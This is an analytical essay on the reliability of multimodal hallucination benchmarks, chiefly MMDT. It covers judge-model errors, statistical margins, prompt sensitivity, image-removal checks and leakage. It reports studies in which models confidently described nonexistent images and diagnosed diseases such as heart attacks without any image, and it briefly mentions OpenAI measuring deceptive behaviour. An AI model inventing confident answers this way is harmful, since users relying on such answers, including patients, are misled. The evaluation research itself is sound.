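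A judge can rank pictures well and still give scores that are too high. People found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got every detail right for 31.0% of GenEval 2's prompts, but Soft-TIFA's whole-prompt score was 44.6%. Soft-TIFA's scores were too high for all eight models, by 3 to 14 points. This is at least partly because Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge gives each detail. If a picture has ten requested details and the judge gives nine a probability of 1 and the last 0.1, the score is 0.79 (the tenth root of 0.1), even though a person would mark the picture as wrong.

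This is also a reason to be careful with judges checked only on averages. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) validates its judge by comparing the judge's ranking of image models with human experts' ranking. That supports using the judge to rank models, but it doesn't show how often the judge misjudges individual images. *GenPuzzle* (2026) also selects its judge using averages, but sends people the outputs that the judge marks as uncertain.

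Agreement on individual questions is more informative. *GenOlympiad* (2026) found that its automatic verdicts matched the majority answer of human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. But on 117 questions that require the judge to ground its answer in evidence from the picture, asking the vision-language model directly gave the human answer only 68.4% of the time. The same model can therefore judge well or poorly, depending on how the benchmark uses it.

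### Judges with the same weaknesses as the models

A vision-language judge can make the same mistakes that a stress test is meant to detect. Suppose a prompt requests a dog with five legs, and the judge has to count the legs in the resulting image. Any of the five models first tested on VLMBias would probably reject a correct picture and accept one with four legs. Likewise, a judge that reads "diffcult" as "difficult" would penalise an image model for correctly copying a misspelling. An OCR program that doesn't depend on a large language model is safer for that test.

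Evaluators are also weak on prompts that ask for something to be absent. *DynEval* (2026) shows an existing trained evaluator, EvalMuse, failing on negation and counting. The paper promotes a rival evaluator, so its examples don't show how common the problem is, but scoring MMDT's counterfactual prompts requires both skills.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested systematically for such blind spots. They introduced one error into each good answer or image, such as a sign reading "COEFEE", and checked whether the judge detected it. Their benchmark has more than 4,000 altered outputs, and the four judges included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on generated images than on text answers. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

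People had removed alterations that were too obvious, so these are failure rates for subtle errors, not for typical outputs. The judges also did better when they saw the good and altered versions side by side. A stress test usually can't use that method because it has to decide whether a single picture is correct. But it can ask about the exact detail at risk instead of asking for an overall score.

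MMDT uses its automatic judges both to choose the hard image prompts and to score the final results, which can amplify the judges' errors. If LLaVA never labels a hydrant "immaculate", all three surrogate models will seem to fail a prompt that asks for an immaculate hydrant. The filter will then keep the prompt, and LLaVA will mark every other model wrong on it too. Human reviewers who check only the prompt and its label won't notice the problem, because both are fine. They would need to look at some of the surrogates' images that LLaVA marked wrong.

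A second judge from another model family helps expose such errors. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge and found the same top three image models, but the next three changed order. Gemini had written the checklists that both judges used, so the two sets of scores weren't fully independent. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which answer the same questions. It also uses InternVL3.5 to check for visual styles that the prompt didn't request.

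Two judges may still make the same mistake, such as missing extra legs. The designer should therefore have people check some of the outputs on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree. For the five-legged dog, it would also help to test each judge on a few pictures with a known number of legs before using it for scoring.

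## What the scores establish and what they leave out

A results table usually gives each score to a tenth of a percentage point, whether ten items or a thousand lie behind it. The real precision depends mostly on the number of items:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the accuracy measured on the test and n is the number of items. For a model that gets half of 100 items right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100), or about 10 points, so its accuracy on similar items could plausibly be from 40% to 60%.

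| Items | Margin at 50% accuracy | Gap needed to separate two models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 125 | 9 points | 12 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

The last column treats the two models' errors as independent. In practice, models often fail the same items, so comparing their answers item by item can detect smaller gaps. MMDT's tables contain only percentages, so they don't allow that comparison. The margin also covers only the uncertainty from which items happened to be in the test. Wrong answer keys and judge errors add more.

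Small tests are still common. *DreamRealm* (2026) reports results on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 answers, and on MMVP, which has 150 pairs of questions. For scores near 50%, the margins of error on these tests are about 10 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) shows how such margins affect a ranking. It describes a competition between programs that detect hallucinations. The organisers redrew the test items at random 25,000 times and ranked the programs each time. For the top team in English, the 95% interval ran from first to tenth place.

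### Cells with seven questions

Some of MMDT's scores are based on far fewer than 100 items. In the historical part of the co-occurrence scenario, nearly all image-to-text scores for counts, attributes, spatial relations and actions are multiples of one seventh, such as 14.3%, 42.9% and 85.7%, so each of these tasks probably has only seven historical questions. The published totals fit this inference. For example, the counting scores imply 33 questions about usual companions, 15 about rare pairs and 7 about historical scenes, which add up to the 55 counting questions MMDT lists.

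A score of 42.9% then means three right answers out of seven. The formula above is unreliable for so few items, but a method suited to small samples gives an interval of about 16% to 75%.

These few questions also strongly affect the averages, because Xu and colleagues weight the three subsets equally. On attributes, LLaVA averages 60.8% and GPT-4V 50.7%. But if every question counted equally, GPT-4V would lead, with 82 of 119 right (68.9%) to LLaVA's 78 (65.5%). The order changes because LLaVA got four of the seven historical questions right and GPT-4V got one.

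The same arithmetic raises a doubt about Flux's first place among text-to-image models in this scenario. The scores of the six older models fit 17 historical object prompts, allowing for an occasional missing picture, but Flux's 45.0% doesn't, since 7 of 17 is 41.2% and 8 of 17 is 47.1%. Several other scores for Flux and Nova Canvas also require more prompts than MMDT lists. Xu and colleagues may have given these two models a different set of prompts. If so, the two models' scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

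### Which rankings survive

Each scenario average covers 400 or 500 items, so a lead of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. For co-occurrence, this threshold rises to about 8 points because the cells are small.

| Scenario | Text-to-image leader and lead | Image-to-text leader and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | DALL·E 3, 0.7 points | Nova Pro, 3.2 points |
| Distraction | DALL·E 3, 1.6 points | Nova Pro, 4.5 points |
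| Counterfactual reasoning | **DALL·E 3, 13.2 points** | GPT-4o, 3.4 points |
| Co-occurrence | Flux, 3.8 points | GPT-4o, 2.3 points |
| Misleading | **DALL·E 3, 9.8 points** | **Nova Lite, 9.6 points** |
| OCR | **Flux, 26.4 points** | Llama 3.2, 2.0 points |

Of the leads, only the four in bold are clear. Some results further down the rankings are also clear, such as LLaVA's last place on counterfactual questions, 8 points behind the next model.

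For the average over all six scenarios, the threshold is about 2.5 points. Nova Pro (46.9%), Nova Lite (45.6%), GPT-4o (45.1% after correcting its misleading score) and Llama 3.2 (44.6%) differ from each other by less than that. If Nova Pro's zero on rare pairs is a fault in the test, its lead over GPT-4o grows to about 2.5 points, which is still borderline. MMDT shows that these four models and GPT-4V did better than the other five, none of which averaged more than 35.1%.

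### Models fail in different scenarios

A model that copes well with one kind of trap may do badly with another. These are the scores of four image-to-text models, with their rank among ten:

| Model | Distraction | Counterfactual | Misleading | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-InternVL | 61.1% (5th) | 43.4% (5th) | 8.2% (10th) | 11.0% (10th) |
| Nova Lite | 64.9% (4th) | 36.9% (7th) | 80.4% (1st) | 25.4% (6th) |
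| GPT-4o | 57.8% (8th) | 50.7% (1st) | 46.4% (4th) | 36.8% (2nd) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 48.6% (10th) | 28.1% (9th) | 29.2% (7th) | 35.8% (3rd) |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Across all ten models, the distraction ranking has a correlation of 0.12 with the counterfactual ranking, 0.14 with the misleading ranking and −0.10 with the OCR ranking. The counterfactual and OCR rankings agree more closely, at 0.58, but with only ten models even that could be due to chance.

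Some of the disagreement may come from differences in scoring and in how Xu and colleagues selected the items. But a good score with red boxes evidently doesn't predict a good score on false premises, so "robust to hallucination" is too broad a description for any of these models.

MMDT's overall average obscures this because it weights all six scenarios equally, a mix no real application is likely to have. Averaging only the scenarios for false claims and visual clutter gives Nova Lite 72.7% and GPT-4o 52.1%. Averaging only those for hypothetical questions and reading text puts GPT-4o ahead, 43.8% to 31.2%. For choosing a model, an average weighted to match the intended use, or the scores on the relevant scenarios alone, would be more useful.

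The overall average also does not estimate how often a model hallucinates. Xu and colleagues write that averages below 50% highlight "prevalent hallucination issues", but they chose most of the items because other models had failed on them.

### Repeated and reworded tests

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested hallucination benchmarks for both. They ran 20 versions of nine open image-to-text models on each benchmark, then repeated the test with a different random seed and again with reworded questions. They also had people check a sample of the answers for hallucinations. The table shows how strongly the models' original scores correlated with each set of results.

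| Benchmark | Format | Repeated test | Reworded test | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Open questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

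Repeating a test changes the results little on average, but the models ranked highest can differ between runs even when the correlation is 0.91. Only two of GAVIE's original top five models stayed in the top five after the second run.

Rewording the prompt matters much more, and in caption tests this is mostly because it changes the caption's length, as it was with CHAIR. When "Describe the image" became "Provide a description of the image", the average caption from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and its share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

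Yan and colleagues reworded yes-or-no questions by negating them, which reverses the correct answer, as in "Is there no chair in the image?" They attribute the low correlation to models' habit of preferring one answer. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a failure to notice the negation. Otter scored 59.5% on AMBER's original questions and 43.8% on the negated ones. If Otter had given the same answer to both versions of every question, it would have scored 40.5% on the negated ones (100 − 59.5), and either cause could produce that result. A rewording without a negation, such as "Can you see a chair?", would better test whether wording matters.

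HQH is the researchers' own benchmark, designed to fix the weaknesses they measured in the others, so its good results are unsurprising. But its scoring is useful because it counts wrong answers and additional false claims separately. GLM-4V gave fewer wrong answers than an early version of Qwen-VL (32% against 40%), but slightly more of its responses contained some hallucination (42% against 40%). GLM-4V often added false details to a correct answer, which an accuracy score would not show.

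### Whether scores predict other errors

POPE's correlation of 0.96 with human judgement shows that its automatic scoring works, but a model with a high POPE score may not hallucinate less when it writes a description or answers a customer.

Some evidence links a model's answers to short questions with the accuracy of its long descriptions. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) broke LLaVA's long descriptions into single claims and turned each into a yes-or-no question for the same model. When LLaVA answered "no", contradicting its own description, the claim was a hallucination 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. These figures don't measure how many hallucinations the check missed, and it would miss all of them in a model that always answers "yes".

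*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures how much each model relies on misleading cues and tests whether this predicts hallucination on two other benchmarks. It does, but the test included only nine models that had not been used to develop the measure. On one benchmark, the 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.16 to 1.00, so the correlation could be anything from weak to perfect.

No study seems to have directly tested whether the main hallucination benchmarks for image models rank the same models in the same order. Research on other AI benchmarks gives reason to doubt that they do. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that tests of supposedly the same skill can rank models very differently, sometimes in reverse order.

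The same benchmark can produce different rankings when different projects run it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own model rankings with those from HELM, another evaluation project. On ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.74. On four others, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because the two projects prompted the models differently. The comparison covers three models, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a benchmark's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

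None of these studies compares test scores with errors in ordinary use. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes how the company uses conversations representative of real use to estimate how often the model breaks its rules or behaves deceptively. People could similarly check models' answers to a representative sample of real questions about images, which would show whether models that do well on stress tests also make fewer mistakes for their users.

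### Removing the image

A simple check on any image question is to ask it without the image. If the model still answers, it either inferred the answer from the text or made it up.

In August 2025, OpenAI ran this test on questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

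*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates on its own test, Phantom-0, which has 200 questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of instructions benchmarks often add, most reached 90% to 100%. The contrast with GPT-5's 9% suggests that the result depends heavily on the questions and instructions, so one developer's figure for one set of charts is weak evidence about missing images in general.

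Asadi and colleagues also ran six ordinary benchmarks without their images. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right with or without an image. The published counts for GPT-5.1 make it possible to remove the effect of guessing:

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Kept after subtracting chance |
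|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (four options) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (five options) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (five options) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

For MMMU-Pro, the last figure is (47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25). Even after this correction, GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when it can't see the images.

Some of this may be legitimate reasoning from text such as a patient's history. But questions can also contain unintended clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions without any X-rays, and it beat the leading image models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

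Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks above when three models were compared. Lucky guesses could account for much of this, because if three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

The researchers report that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. On both, the second and third models swapped places and ended up 1.1 and 2.0 points apart, respectively. With 428 and 514 questions left, neither gap is large enough to show which model is better.

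B-Clean also depends on how the designer words the prompt. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess, so a designer who looks for faulty questions by asking a model to guess will miss some.

How much the image helps also varies by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that including the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points across ten domains.

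Hallucination benchmarks would also benefit from a check in which the model gets the questions without the images. It would expose MMDT's question about the surfboard and the garden bench, which contains its own answer. However, MMDT's scoring of misleading questions would have to change first, because the reply "No image was provided" would count as correct simply for containing a negative word.

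### What the scenarios don't cover

MMDT has no scenario for a failed image upload, which is an ordinary event that can have serious consequences. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying an image. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it gave normal results and refusals combined.

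MMDT can't cover every such case, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on their guesses about what will make models fail. They had little else to base the tests on because they couldn't inspect the closed models' training data. Collecting real complaints from users would be a useful supplement, since these can reveal failures that no one thought to test for.

MMDT's material is also narrow in range, since most of its items come from COCO's everyday scenes. A score on photographs of kitchens and baseball games is weak evidence of how a model handles the videos, invoices and prescriptions that later benchmarks have added.

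MMDT's prompts and questions are in English, and a test in one language can be misleading. For example, GPT Image 1.5's results on drawing text were excellent in English but poor in Chinese.

Each item is also a single exchange, so the scores don't show whether a model would build on its own earlier mistake in a conversation. They don't cover requests to revise a generated image, such as "Keep everything but remove the ball", where the model can also damage parts that were right.

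### How scores age

MMDT's items are public, so developers may have trained newer models on them, deliberately or not. A higher score might therefore reflect memorized answers. Asadi and colleagues found a possible sign of this in other benchmarks, where models that weren't given the images answered more accurately when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name.

MMDT's recipe can be used to test for leakage because it automates most of the writing. The designer could generate 500 new items with the same instructions, the same kind of source photographs and the original surrogate models, then compare scores on the old and new sets. A model that scores more than about 6 points higher on the old set has probably seen some of it. Newer surrogates would select harder items, and the resulting gap would look like leakage.

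The scores also come from older models. Xu and colleagues tested model versions available by early 2025 and warn that their results may not hold as developers update the models. The best score on VLMBias rose from below 20% to at least 60% in about a year, so a failure by GPT-4o is no longer good evidence about the leading models. The scenarios stay useful longer than the scores, but each needs to be rerun on current models, and some need harder items.

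Xu and colleagues plan to generate new test data and keep it private. This protects against leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the labels, as Neuhaus and Hein did with POPE. An independent audit of the private set would help. It could report figures like those in *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of false premises. In a sample of 200 items, people confirmed 99.1% of the labels for absent objects and 95.3% of those for present ones, and they agreed with the automatic judge on 95.5% of the answers. Designers could also publish each private set after replacing it, so that others can check the old scores.
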